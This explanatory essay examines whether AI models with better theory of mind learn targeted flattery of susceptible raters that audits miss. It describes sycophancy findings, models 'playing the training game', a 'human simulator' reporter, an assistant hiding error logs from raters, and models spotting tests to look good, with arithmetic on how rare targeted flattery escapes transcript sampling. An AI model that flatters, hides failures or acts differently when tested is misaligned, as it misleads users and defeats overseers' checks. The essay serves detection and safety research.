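# Whether Better Theory of Mind in AI Models Makes Rater-Pleasing Harder to Detect

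## Raters, theory of mind and what detection means

Developers train chatbots and coding assistants partly on scores. A person picks the better of two answers, or a program tests the model's code, and training then makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. The scores are an imperfect measure of what the developer cares about, such as whether the answer is correct, so a model can also learn habits that raise its score without improving its answers. These habits are called approval-seeking. The best-known kind is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or going easy on the person addressed.

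An evaluator is the person or system that gives the score. A human evaluator is a rater, whether a paid annotator or a user pressing a thumbs-up button. An automated evaluator is a grader, such as a software test suite or a language model acting as judge. The worry is that models that understand their evaluators better will learn to tailor how they please each one, and that nobody will notice.

### How feedback training works

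A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows, describes a three-stage recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers fine-tune the model on questions paired with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. They then ask people which responses to the same prompt they prefer, and train a second model, called the reward model, on those choices. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce responses like the ones that scored well.

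The reward model turns a response into a single number, r. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal numbers mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means raters prefer A about 88% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until these probabilities agree with the choices raters made. If raters chose A because it flattered them, A still gets the higher number. Unless developers tell the reward model who each rater was, r blends all the raters' preferences.

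One widely used method of updating the model compares responses within a group. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, which subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a model writes four comments on an essay and they score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the values are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the top comment more likely and the bottom one less likely. If the top comment scored highest because it flattered a weak essay, training makes flattery more likely.

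Some methods skip the reward model and update the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Others replace human preference with an automatic check, which works where answers can be verified, as in mathematics or code. All of these methods count as feedback training because they make a model more likely to produce what its evaluators scored highly.

Evaluators sometimes give high scores to sycophancy. The classic evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had a simulated user state each of 266 misconceptions, then compared replies that agreed with the user against replies that corrected the mistake. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the error usually scored higher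 than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. Human crd-workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These sycophantic replies were strong because the researchers drew 4,096 samples for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowd-workers had no internet access, and they were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so flattery can't explain their errors. They were persuaded by well-written arguments for false claims, which is a different weakness from liking praise, even if both produce the same bad training signal.

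Newer data are more mixed. Bhattacharjee's team, at Meta, measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset of human choices, 8.6 in a second and 1.5 in a third, and much of it came from cases where the user was right and agreement was the correct response. The datasets differed when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for a dataset called Community Alignment slightly disfavored it, by 2.3. A general human taste for flattery does not explain these results very well. Different raters, working under different instructions, reward different things, so a model could gain by telling the raters apart.

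### Blanket and targeted approval-seeking

A writing assistant whose users rate its comments might praise every essay, because praise tends to get good ratings. This is blanket approval-seeking, which is the same toward every evaluator. Or the assistant might criticize most essays frankly and save its praise for writers who seem insecure, such as those who apologize for the draft in advance, because those writers punish criticism with a thumbs-down. This is targeted approval-seeking, which varies with what the model infers about the particular evaluator. A susceptible rater is one who, like these writers, gives higher scores to flattery or false reassurance.

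A colleague who skims ten conversations will spot an assistant that praises everything. An assistant that praises selectively could pass for tactful, and sometimes it would be, since a nervous writer may well learn more from gentle comments. Adapting to a person is approval-seeking only when it raises the score without improving the quality of the response, and that is hard to judge from the outside.

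Real models have shown behavior close to the essay example. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four language models for feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays and changed only a line describing the student. When the line gave the student's race, or said the student had a learning disability or was an English learner, the feedback on the identical essay often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. But the students didn't rate the feedback, and the bias resembles one that education researchers have documented in human teachers, so the models may have absorbed it from ordinary text. The models were also fairly old; the best known was GPT-4o. The study shows that praise can depend on who the writer seems to be, but not that feedback training taught the models to seek anyone's approval.

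The user's own attitude also affects how models respond. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and colder feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question and counted how often the models went along with claims they should have challenged. A profile that matched the user raised that rate by about 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else changed the rate little. Even with no profile, the models wrongly agreed 34.2% of the time when the user's message signaled little openness to disagreement, and 14.0% when it signaled a lot. The users were synthetic and the experiment did not trace the habit to any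 stage of training, but it is fairly convincing evidence that agreement depends on the user.

### Theory of mind, and whether a test suite has one to model

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or will judge, and to predict its behavior from that. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them lets one predict what others will do. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videotapes of a man struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and then had her choose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

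That result has rival explanations that also apply, almost unchanged, to language models. Sarah may have recognized a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, without considering what the man wanted. Or she may have picked what she would do in his place. Premack and Woodruff proposed testing the second explanation by changing the actor while keeping the problem the same. If Sarah's choices depend on which man is in the film, she can't simply be consulting her own preferences. The equivalent test for a language model is to change the evaluator while keeping the task the same.

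The concept of theory of mind applies less clearly to automated graders. A suite of software tests has no beliefs or desires. To predict its verdict, a model needs to work out which inputs the tests cover and what output they accept, which is closer to knowing software than to knowing people. Language models acting as judges fall somewhere between test suites and people, as do reward models, whose scores imitate the preferences of human raters. Primatologists have long argued over a similar ambiguity. *Chimpanzee minds* sets out the hypothesis that humans and chimpanzees reason about much the same behavior, but humans can also describe it in terms of mental states. Likewise, a model might predict an evaluator's verdicts very well from patterns in past scores without representing any belief or desire.

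Predicting a grader resembles modeling a mind, but a model could be excellent at one and mediocre at the other. Experiments with graders can still show that training encourages a model to track whatever scores it, but they are weaker evidence that better insight into people would have the same effect.

### The four links

The claim that better theory of mind makes approval-seeking harder to detect is really four claims in a row.

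1. Prediction: as models improve, they predict more accurately what their evaluators will approve of. Higher scores on theory-of-mind benchmarks would not settle this, since a model could ace short stories about false beliefs and still misjudge a tired annotator.
2. Reward: feedback training gives higher scores to a model that uses those predictions. This fails if the scores follow quality closely. It also fails if the model has no clue who will do the scoring. A paid annotator often judges a conversation that somebody else wrote, as the crowd-workers in the misconception experiment did, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up has just spent the whole conversation revealing things about themselves.
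3. Targeting: the behavior that training produces is targeted. It might stay blanket instead, if flattering everyone earns nearly as much and is easier to learn. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did get targeting in an experiment with simulated users.
4. Detection: people and tools catch the targeted behavior less often than they would have caught the blanket kind.

Each link can hold while the others fail. Models might understand raters very well but gain nothing from it because the raters are careful, or they might learn targeted flattery that a simple test exposes. The whole chain requires all four links, so someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the chain about a 41% chance.

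### Where someone could notice

Detecting approval-seeking means telling it apart from honest good work without wrongly flagging much of that work. If fewer cases are caught, the behavior may have become rarer or just harder to see. Six sources of evidence could reveal it: the rater's own judgment, spot checks of transcripts, sycophancy benchmarks, the model's written reasoning, its internal activations, and tests that vary the evaluator.

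Raters are badly placed to detect rater-pleasing, because it scores well precisely when they don't notice it or don't mind it. OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example. The update to GPT-4o that the company released in April 2025 had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations generally looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the user tests and evaluations and released the update, then began rolling it back within days because the model was flattering people and validating their doubts and anger.

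The experts who came closest to catching the flattery were doing spot checks, and they could sense it because the model's behavior had changed for them too. If the model had flattered only susceptible users, they might have noticed nothing wrong. Random sampling of transcripts is of limited help. If 1 conversation in 50 involves a susceptible rater and the model flatters only in those conversations, a reviewer who reads 30 transcripts has about a 45% chance of seeing even one example. The reviewer must then recognize it as flattery without the obvious comparison, which is the model's feedback on the same essay from a confident writer.

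OpenAI had no sycophancy benchmark in its launch process at the time. Such benchmarks give a model fixed prompts and count the sycophantic replies, so what they catch depends on what their designers thought to include. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, point out that in most of them, users state a belief that the tester can check against a known truth. People asking for personal advice rarely state their assumptions, and a sycophantic model leaves those assumptions unchallenged. On posts from a Reddit forum where the crowd had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the eight models they tested sided with the writer 42% of the time on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model in their tests, though an earlier benchmark had ranked it the most sycophantic. Because rankings can differ this much, I would not put much weight on a single benchmark score, and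 a benchmark that never varies the user can't reveal targeting at all.

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which can reveal rater-pleasing because it sometimes discusses what the evaluator will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) warns against relying on this text, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Activation monitors try to detect such beliefs by reading the model's internal states. The paper cites Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, where an activation monitor found signs of grader awareness (an internal representation that something will score the output) in training episodes whose reasoning never mentioned grading. Grader awareness doesn't establish rater-pleasing, though, because a model can register that a grader exists and still do the task honestly.

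A contrast test measures rater-pleasing directly by changing only the evaluator, or the model's beliefs about the evaluator, and comparing the outputs. Højmark's team fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain Python style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. If the first copy then used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the 50-point gap would measure how far the model sides with the grader over the user. The preferences need to conflict because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it, and the researchers could not tell whom the model was trying to please.

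A model can invalidate this kind of test by recognizing it. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which a model identifies the conflict between grader and user as a test and picks the answer it expects to look good. This is one reason they planted the beliefs through training rather than in the prompt. Tests that compare a model's behavior across evaluators also miss approval-seeking aimed at everyone, because it produces no difference to measure. Targeted flattery does produce a difference, so here the fourth link could be reversed, making better-aimed flattery easier to catch. That depends on the tester varying the right trait. A tester who varies only the essay writer's age may miss flattery that depends on the writer's confidence.

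## Theoretical arguments for and against the claim

Long before developers trained chatbots on ratings, economists explained why a worker might try to learn the boss's opinion instead of working on the problem. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) analyzed firms that judge their workers subjectively. These firms have to reward effort, but a supervisor who has no objective measure of a report can do little except compare it with their own opinion. Workers then gain by reporting what the supervisor already thinks.

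Theory of mind can determine whether honesty or conformity pays better, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The supervisor is right 70% of the time, a diligent worker is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the worker gets a bonus for agreeing with the supervisor. An honest worker earns the bonus when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. A worker who instead reports a guess at the supervisor's opinion earns it whenever the guess is right. If the guesses are 60% accurate, honesty pays slightly better. If they are 90% accurate, conformity pays much better, although only 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the reports are then true. Even an honest worker who was always right would earn the bonus only 70% of the time.

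So a better reading of the supervisor can make conformity profitable without any change in the bonus, which supports the reward link of the chain. Prendergast showed that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that an optimally designed contract gets both effort and honesty. Their result limits the argument, but rewarding a model through a thumbs-up button is far from an optimal contract.

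An adviser can pander even without bad aims. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the adviser shares the decision-maker's aims, except that the adviser ignores what the decision-maker would gain by rejecting every project. The adviser still sometimes recommends the better-looking project when both of them would be better off with another.

### A model that learns its raters' psychology

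In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on human feedback across a wide range of tasks, until Alex can do scientific research by itself. Alex would learn a lot about its raters during training, because the ratings would reflect what raters notice and get wrong. The developers would also want Alex to understand people, because that makes it more useful. Cotra compares Alex to an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading of essays.

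Cotra then compares two strategies: being honest all the time, and "playing the training game," which means doing whatever looks best to the raters, even where that conflicts with what they intended. Both strategies give the same answer where honesty scores best, but the second scores higher where raters hold a mistaken belief, or notice speed but not fragility. Training therefore favors the second strategy as long as the training data contain some such cases. If developers managed to remove them all, the two strategies would only tie.

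Cotra argued for a much broader claim, that a model able to automate science would eventually try to take control from humans if the company building it raced ahead with only basic safety measures. The claim about rater-pleasing does not depend on a takeover or on a model that can automate science. Cotra also grants that flattery during training would not be a catastrophe in itself, since students and advertisers often do much the same.

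If developers penalize every deception they find and find fewer over time, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned what the developers check. Cotra points out that both explanations predict the same test results, so people on each side could cite the results as support.

### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had already worked on a more precise version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show if a given plan is carried out, and people judge whether the predicted footage looks good. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, might look perfect. But the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the footage correctly.

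An obvious remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer. Two very different reporters could do well in that training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. In a hard case with a fake diamond, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

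A human simulator is a reporter that misuses theory of mind by working out what the evaluator believes and repeating it back. If the evaluator labels every training case correctly, the simulator and an honest reporter score the same, so nothing in the data favors the honest one. If the evaluator makes even one mistake, the simulator copies it and scores higher. The evaluator can't catch the simulator by judging its answers, because they are the answers the evaluator would have given.

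Christiano and colleagues considered one kind of human judge, so their argument doesn't by itself cover targeting individual raters, but it extends easily. If raters make different mistakes, a simulator that can identify the rater will match the labels better than one that simulates an average rater.

The argument includes no estimate of how often this happens. Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that work even in the worst case, so a plausible counterexample was enough for them to reject a method. Later proposals were judged by the same standard. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator would seem to have little use for that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers for choosing among the things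 a human might believe. This shows that the proposal could fail, but it is not evidence that real training would produce such a reporter.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a result that needs no assumptions about what a model represents. Let G be the true value of everything the model did, and let G_obs be the value a rater expects after seeing only the visible part. The overestimation error is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use these to define two ways for a model to go wrong, each relative to some reference model:

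- Deceptive inflation means that the average E⁺ is higher and so is the average G_obs. The model looks better partly because raters overestimate it more.
- Overjustification means that the average E⁻ is lower and so is the average G. Raters underestimate the model less, but its real performance is worse.

Their theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If one model is the best possible according to the ratings but not in truth, and another is the best possible in truth but not according to the ratings, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the second.

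Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log the rater reads. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6, and leaving the software alone is worth 0. A rater who sees a clean log and thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure expects a value of −3. When the installation fails, hiding the error scores 2 points better than showing it, and the rater overestimates the result by 3 points. Hiding the error scores worse than showing it only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/6. Lang and colleagues ran simulations with their own values, and the assistant switched from hiding errors to open logging exactly where the theory predicted.

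The theorem strongly supports the reward link, at least where raters can't see everything, but it doesn't involve theory of mind. An assistant that habitually suppressed all error messages would fit the theorem. The theorem's model also has a single rater with fixed preferences. With several raters, the highest-scoring assistant would hide errors only from the trusting ones, so it would need some way to recognize them.

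### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

A rater's bias makes a model more sycophantic only in some cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, the model starts with some probability of giving each possible response y. Training pushes up the expected score r(y) of its responses but penalizes drift from the starting model. The optimal trade-off multiplies each starting probability by a weight w(y) = e^(βr(y)), then divides by the average weight so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores.

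Now let A(y) be 1 if the response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let E mean an average over the starting model's responses. The condition follows in three steps:

1. Before training, the rate of agreement is E[A].
2. After training, it is E[A·w] / E[w].
3. The change is (E[A·w] − E[A]·E[w]) / E[w], which equals Cov(A, w) / E[w].

The average weight E[w] is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive. Because A is either 0 or 1, this means that agreeing responses have a higher average weight than correcting ones. When training changes the model only slightly, agreement rises if agreeing responses have the higher average score.

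Stronger training can turn a fall in agreement into a rise. Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 4. Corrections score higher on average (1 versus 0.4), and at β = 0.1 agreement falls slightly, to 29%. But at β = 1 the average weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 54.6 = 6.36 for agreeing responses and 2.72 for corrections, so agreement rises to 50%. A model that understood its raters well could presumably write more of those charming responses, so theory of mind could increase sycophancy even if the average flattering answer scores badly.

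The scores come from raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response to the correcting one in each pairing, then average over all the pairings. For a reward model that can fit the raters' choices exactly, agreement has the higher average score if and only if this average is positive. Agreement can therefore score lower even when raters usually prefer it in most pairings. For example, if raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairings and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.28, so correction has the higher average score.

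Shapira and colleagues added a false belief to each of many questions, then generated 64 responses agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it. They scored the responses with public reward models, and agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. So the theory predicts the direction of the change well, and on most of these prompts the change was toward honesty.

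The condition applies to each prompt separately, so in the idealized mathematics, training can raise flattery in conversations where it is rewarded and lower it everywhere else, as if the model could tell any two conversations apart. Real models have to infer from the text whether this user will reward flattery, and better theory of mind would bring them closer to the ideal. Learning to target flattery also requires scores that differ between raters in a way the prompt reveals, which is more likely when users rate their own conversations. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings by independent annotators, because users who hold the misconception in their prompt will prefer answers that agree with it.

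### A worked example of targeting and auditing

An example combines the four links. Suppose 2% of raters are susceptible, the same share as in one of Williams, Carroll and colleagues' training experiments. Suppose also that flattery earns an average of 0.4 points more than an honest response from a susceptible rater and 0.1 points less from anyone else. A model that never flatters therefore has a net gain of 0.

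Flattering every rater gains an average of 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 per conversation from the 2% of raters who are susceptible and loses 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 on the rest, for a net of −0.090. If s is the share of susceptible raters, flattering everyone produces a net gain only when 0.4s > 0.1(1 − s), so s must be over 20%.

Next, suppose the model can roughly predict which raters are susceptible, and flatters 60% of them and 20% of the others. It gains 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0048 and loses 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0196, for a net of about −0.015, which is much better than flattering everyone but still worse than honesty.

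Finally, suppose the model can identify susceptible raters well enough to flatter 90% of them and only 1% of the others. It gains 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.0072 and loses 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00098, so flattery now produces a net gain of about 0.006.

Flattery appears in 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.8% of this last model's conversations. If an auditor reads 50 random transcripts, the chance that none contains flattery is (1 − 0.0278)^50, or about 24%. The auditor would need to read 107 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

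| Model | Flatters susceptible raters | Flatters others | Net score per conversation | Conversations with flattery | Chance that 50 transcripts miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | 100% | 100% | −0.090 | 100% | 0% |
| Rough targeting | 60% | 20% | −0.015 | 21% | under 0.01% |
| Sharp targeting | 90% | 1% | +0.006 | 2.8% | 24% |

With these gains and losses, targeting produces a net gain if the model flatters susceptible raters more than 12.25 times as often as others (0.098 divided by 0.008). The ratio is 3 for rough targeting and 90 for sharp targeting. Better theory of mind thus turns the incentive from negative to positive and also makes the flattery rarer.

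The example assumes that susceptibility shows in the conversation, that the gains and losses from flattery stay fixed, and that nobody penalizes the model later for flattery that an audit uncovers. It also assumes that the auditor recognizes flattery every time, which is optimistic. Finally, it assumes that training can find a strategy worth only 0.006 points per conversation. This is more plausible than it may seem, because methods that compare responses to the same prompt would register the full 0.4-point difference whenever a susceptible rater came up. But the model could easily learn to flatter other raters too, which loses points, so the result depends on whether it can limit flattery to susceptible raters.

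### Does a model need to want approval?

In Cotra's story, Alex pursues high scores, but feedback training doesn't guarantee that a model will do this. When a response scores well, training strengthens whatever processes inside the model produced it. If the model was thinking about an essay when it wrote a good comment on it, training strengthens that thinking. So a model that training selected for getting approval doesn't necessarily want approval. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but most people don't try to have as many as possible.

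This objection seriously weakens predictions about what a model will do in wholly new situations, but the four links in the argument still hold. Training could teach a model to praise any draft that comes with an apology because praise scored well in such conversations, and the model need not represent a rater or a score to learn this. Its flattery would still be targeted, and an auditor reading random transcripts would still tend to miss it.

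Language models have read about raters, rewards and flattery before feedback training begins, so an older version of the objection does not fit them. It holds that training can't strengthen thoughts about reward early on, because a model that knows nothing about reward won't have such thoughts. That may be true of a robot that learns from scratch.

Rater-pleasing may be harder to detect when a model pursues approval than when it acts from habit. A model with the apology habit will show it in any test that includes an apology. A model that pursues approval could work out new tactics for new evaluators, and could behave honestly when it suspects a test. Researchers still disagree about how much of current models' behavior comes from learned reflexes and how much from flexible pursuit of reward, so the more worrying version of the claim, which assumes flexible pursuit, deserves less confidence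 than the simple one.

### Simple habits may come first

Tracking each rater's weaknesses is complicated, and training tends to find simple patterns first. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that neural networks fit simpler functions earlier, and that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can correct some of the weaker model's mistakes. A model might therefore learn to do good work and treat the ratings of a few susceptible people as noise. In the worked example, complete honesty scores only 0.006 points per conversation less than sharp targeting, so the model has little incentive to learn the more complicated strategy.

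Harris and colleagues also explain why this won't remove every error. Some of raters' mistakes are systematic, and a simple rule such as agreeing with the user can exploit many of them at once. Such a rule would produce blanket approval-seeking, which is easier to notice. But a model that learns a simple rule first can still refine it later if doing so earns higher ratings. The refinement may be quite small, because a model that has read millions of conversations can probably already recognize an insecure writer and only needs to learn to respond with praise.

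Cotra considers it risky to bet that training powerful enough to produce very capable models will still leave them honest when a well-known alternative scores better. Simplicity doesn't reliably favor honesty either. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, simulating a human is simpler than translating what the predictor represents. How simple a habit is depends on what the model already knows, which can't be determined from theory. It seems reasonable to expect models to learn blanket habits first, but not to assume they won't learn targeted ones later.

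### Reading true intentions

Theory of mind should also make models more helpful. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a tax return. The user might want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how taxes work, and a model that can infer the user's goal will give a better answer. Feedback training tends to generalize from thousands of other people, and inferring what this user wants could also counteract that tendency. Street adds that the inference has to be accurate, since a model that mistakes a complaint about a boss for a wish to resign could do real harm.

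Street also sees a danger that models with good theory of mind will learn to please raters. A voter may want to choose the candidate who will do most for the community, yet prefer answers that don't challenge their own political biases. A model with good theory of mind could recognize both the goal and the preference. But if the voter rates the answer right away, training on that rating rewards the model for serving the preference, so its understanding of the goal doesn't help much.

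A better version of the argument is that insight makes honesty score higher. A model that understands an insecure writer may find a way to criticize the essay that the writer will appreciate, and then flattery gains the model less. In the worked example with sharp targeting, tact would have to cut the gain from flattering a susceptible rater by nearly 90%, from 0.4 to about 0.05, before honesty became the better strategy. That may be possible for some writers, but it is unlikely for someone who wants to hear that a false belief is true.

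Harris and colleagues used evaluator modeling to reduce sycophancy. They trained a small model to judge users' answers to one-digit additions, with a label in each prompt describing how suggestible the evaluator was. The model earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for endorsing it, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility. When the label then described a stricter evaluator than any in training, the model endorsed wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The results varied a lot, and three of the nine training runs did not overcome the original model's sycophancy.

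The experiment suggests that a model can learn to separate the task from the evaluator's weakness if it is given a label describing that weakness. But the same model endorsed more wrong answers when the label described a more suggestible evaluator. It had learned to tailor its approval-seeking to the evaluator, and it was safer only because the researchers controlled the label. Developers have no such label to set to zero when a model infers susceptibility from a user's own messages.

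### Evaluators improve too

Raters can also get better, and developers can train models in ways that allow for raters' limits. Lang and colleagues tried this by giving the training algorithm a correct account of what the simulated rater could see and would believe. The algorithm then found the truly best behavior in three of four test cases where standard training had failed. In the fourth, the rater's choices did not contain enough information to identify what the rater valued. The method also requires developers to know the rater's beliefs, which can differ from person to person. Small errors in that knowledge are guaranteed to do only limited harm if the rater's choices contain enough information.

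Other remedies change the incentives. *On young Turks and yes men* (Häfner and Taylor, 2022) models an employer who pays for research and limits the gains from misreporting by committing in advance to ignore certain recommendations. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the example with a few charming responses, at β = 1, the penalty is ln(6.36/2.72), or about 0.85 points. Applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, but users often only hint at their beliefs.

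Cotra replies that more thoughtful raters change what a model has to exploit without removing the incentive. The yes-man example partly supports this. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time instead of 70%, an honest report earns the bonus 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. Conformity then beats honesty only if guesses about the supervisor's view are more than 74% accurate, up from 62%. Better evaluation therefore makes conformity harder, but whether models can still succeed at it depends on whether they or the evaluators improve faster, which none of the theories predicts.

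Training raters can make the remaining flattery harder to find. Suppose it cuts the susceptible share from 2% to 1%. Sharp targeting would still produce a net gain of about 0.003, and the gain would stay positive until the share fell below about 0.3%. Flattery would appear in only 1.9% of conversations, which is good for users, but the chance that a random sample of 50 transcripts contains none would rise from 24% to 39%.

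A contrast test doesn't depend on how rare susceptible raters are. If a tester submits the same essay twice, once with a sign of insecurity and once without, the sharply targeting model flatters only the insecure writer in 0.9 × 0.99 = 89% of pairs, unless it recognizes the test.

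## What theory-of-mind tests show about language models

Psychologists have tested theory of mind for decades, and their tests are the main evidence on whether models can predict what their evaluators will approve of. The best known is the false-belief test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble was moved. Someone who only keeps track of the marble will say the box. Children start to get this right at around age four.

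That question is first-order, because it concerns one person's belief about the world. If Sally secretly watched through the window, she knows the marble is in the box, but Anne still thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. A question about what Anne thinks Sally thinks is second-order. Rater-pleasing can involve both kinds. A model needs a first-order guess about what an insecure writer hopes to hear in order to flatter them, and a second-order guess about what the writer thinks the model really thinks in order to make the flattery sound sincere.

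### Early successes and trivial changes

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did very well on false-belief tests, and suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such tests that would confuse few people, and GPT-3 failed. *ToMBench* (2024) compares this to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans was really watching the questioner, whose posture changed at the right number. The comparison is meant as a warning against crediting models with theory of mind, but it also shows that an animal can be very good at predicting its evaluator without having the ability being tested.

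Researchers responded with broader and harder tests. James Strachan and colleagues used five kinds of task instead of one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on tests from ExploreToM, a method that searches for stories that models get wrong.

Models that reason before answering do much better on alterations like Ullman's. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories on the same principles, because models might have seen the originals in training. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without reasoning. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "Nike shoes." Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label over his own memory, then corrected itself when asked why. On ten of the fourteen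 altered questions, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and averaged 70% without it.

Nearly every model failed the other four questions. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude's reasoning summary described this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is in plain view, so Adu would see where it had gone. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning helps models find solutions more reliably but doesn't give them a new kind of social understanding. That may be right, but a model that reliably predicts raters could exploit them without a new kind of understanding.

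### Better at feelings than at lines of sight

The broadest of these tests is *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which has 46 kinds of task, most of them adapted from psychology, and over 8,500 multiple-choice entries in Chinese and English. Of the 22 models tested, the Llama 2 models from 2023 scored about 45–55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, from late 2025, scored over 80%. On the kinds of task that earlier benchmarks used, average accuracy clustered around 90–100%, so those tasks can hardly distinguish strong models any more.

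Scores varied widely by type of question. Models mostly scored 80–95% on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language such as irony. The median was only about 20% on questions about what somebody else can perceive, although human annotators agreed on every answer. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions but 62% on one about how seeing leads to knowing, which young children usually master earlier. Tong and colleagues conclude that models imitate theory of mind using patterns in text.

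This profile gives little reason to expect that weak theory of mind will protect raters. A rater usually reads the same text as the model, so the model rarely needs to work out who can see what. Noticing that a writer hopes for praise is more useful, and models are good at that kind of inference. The scores call for some caution because GPT-5.1 drafted most of the questions before people checked them.

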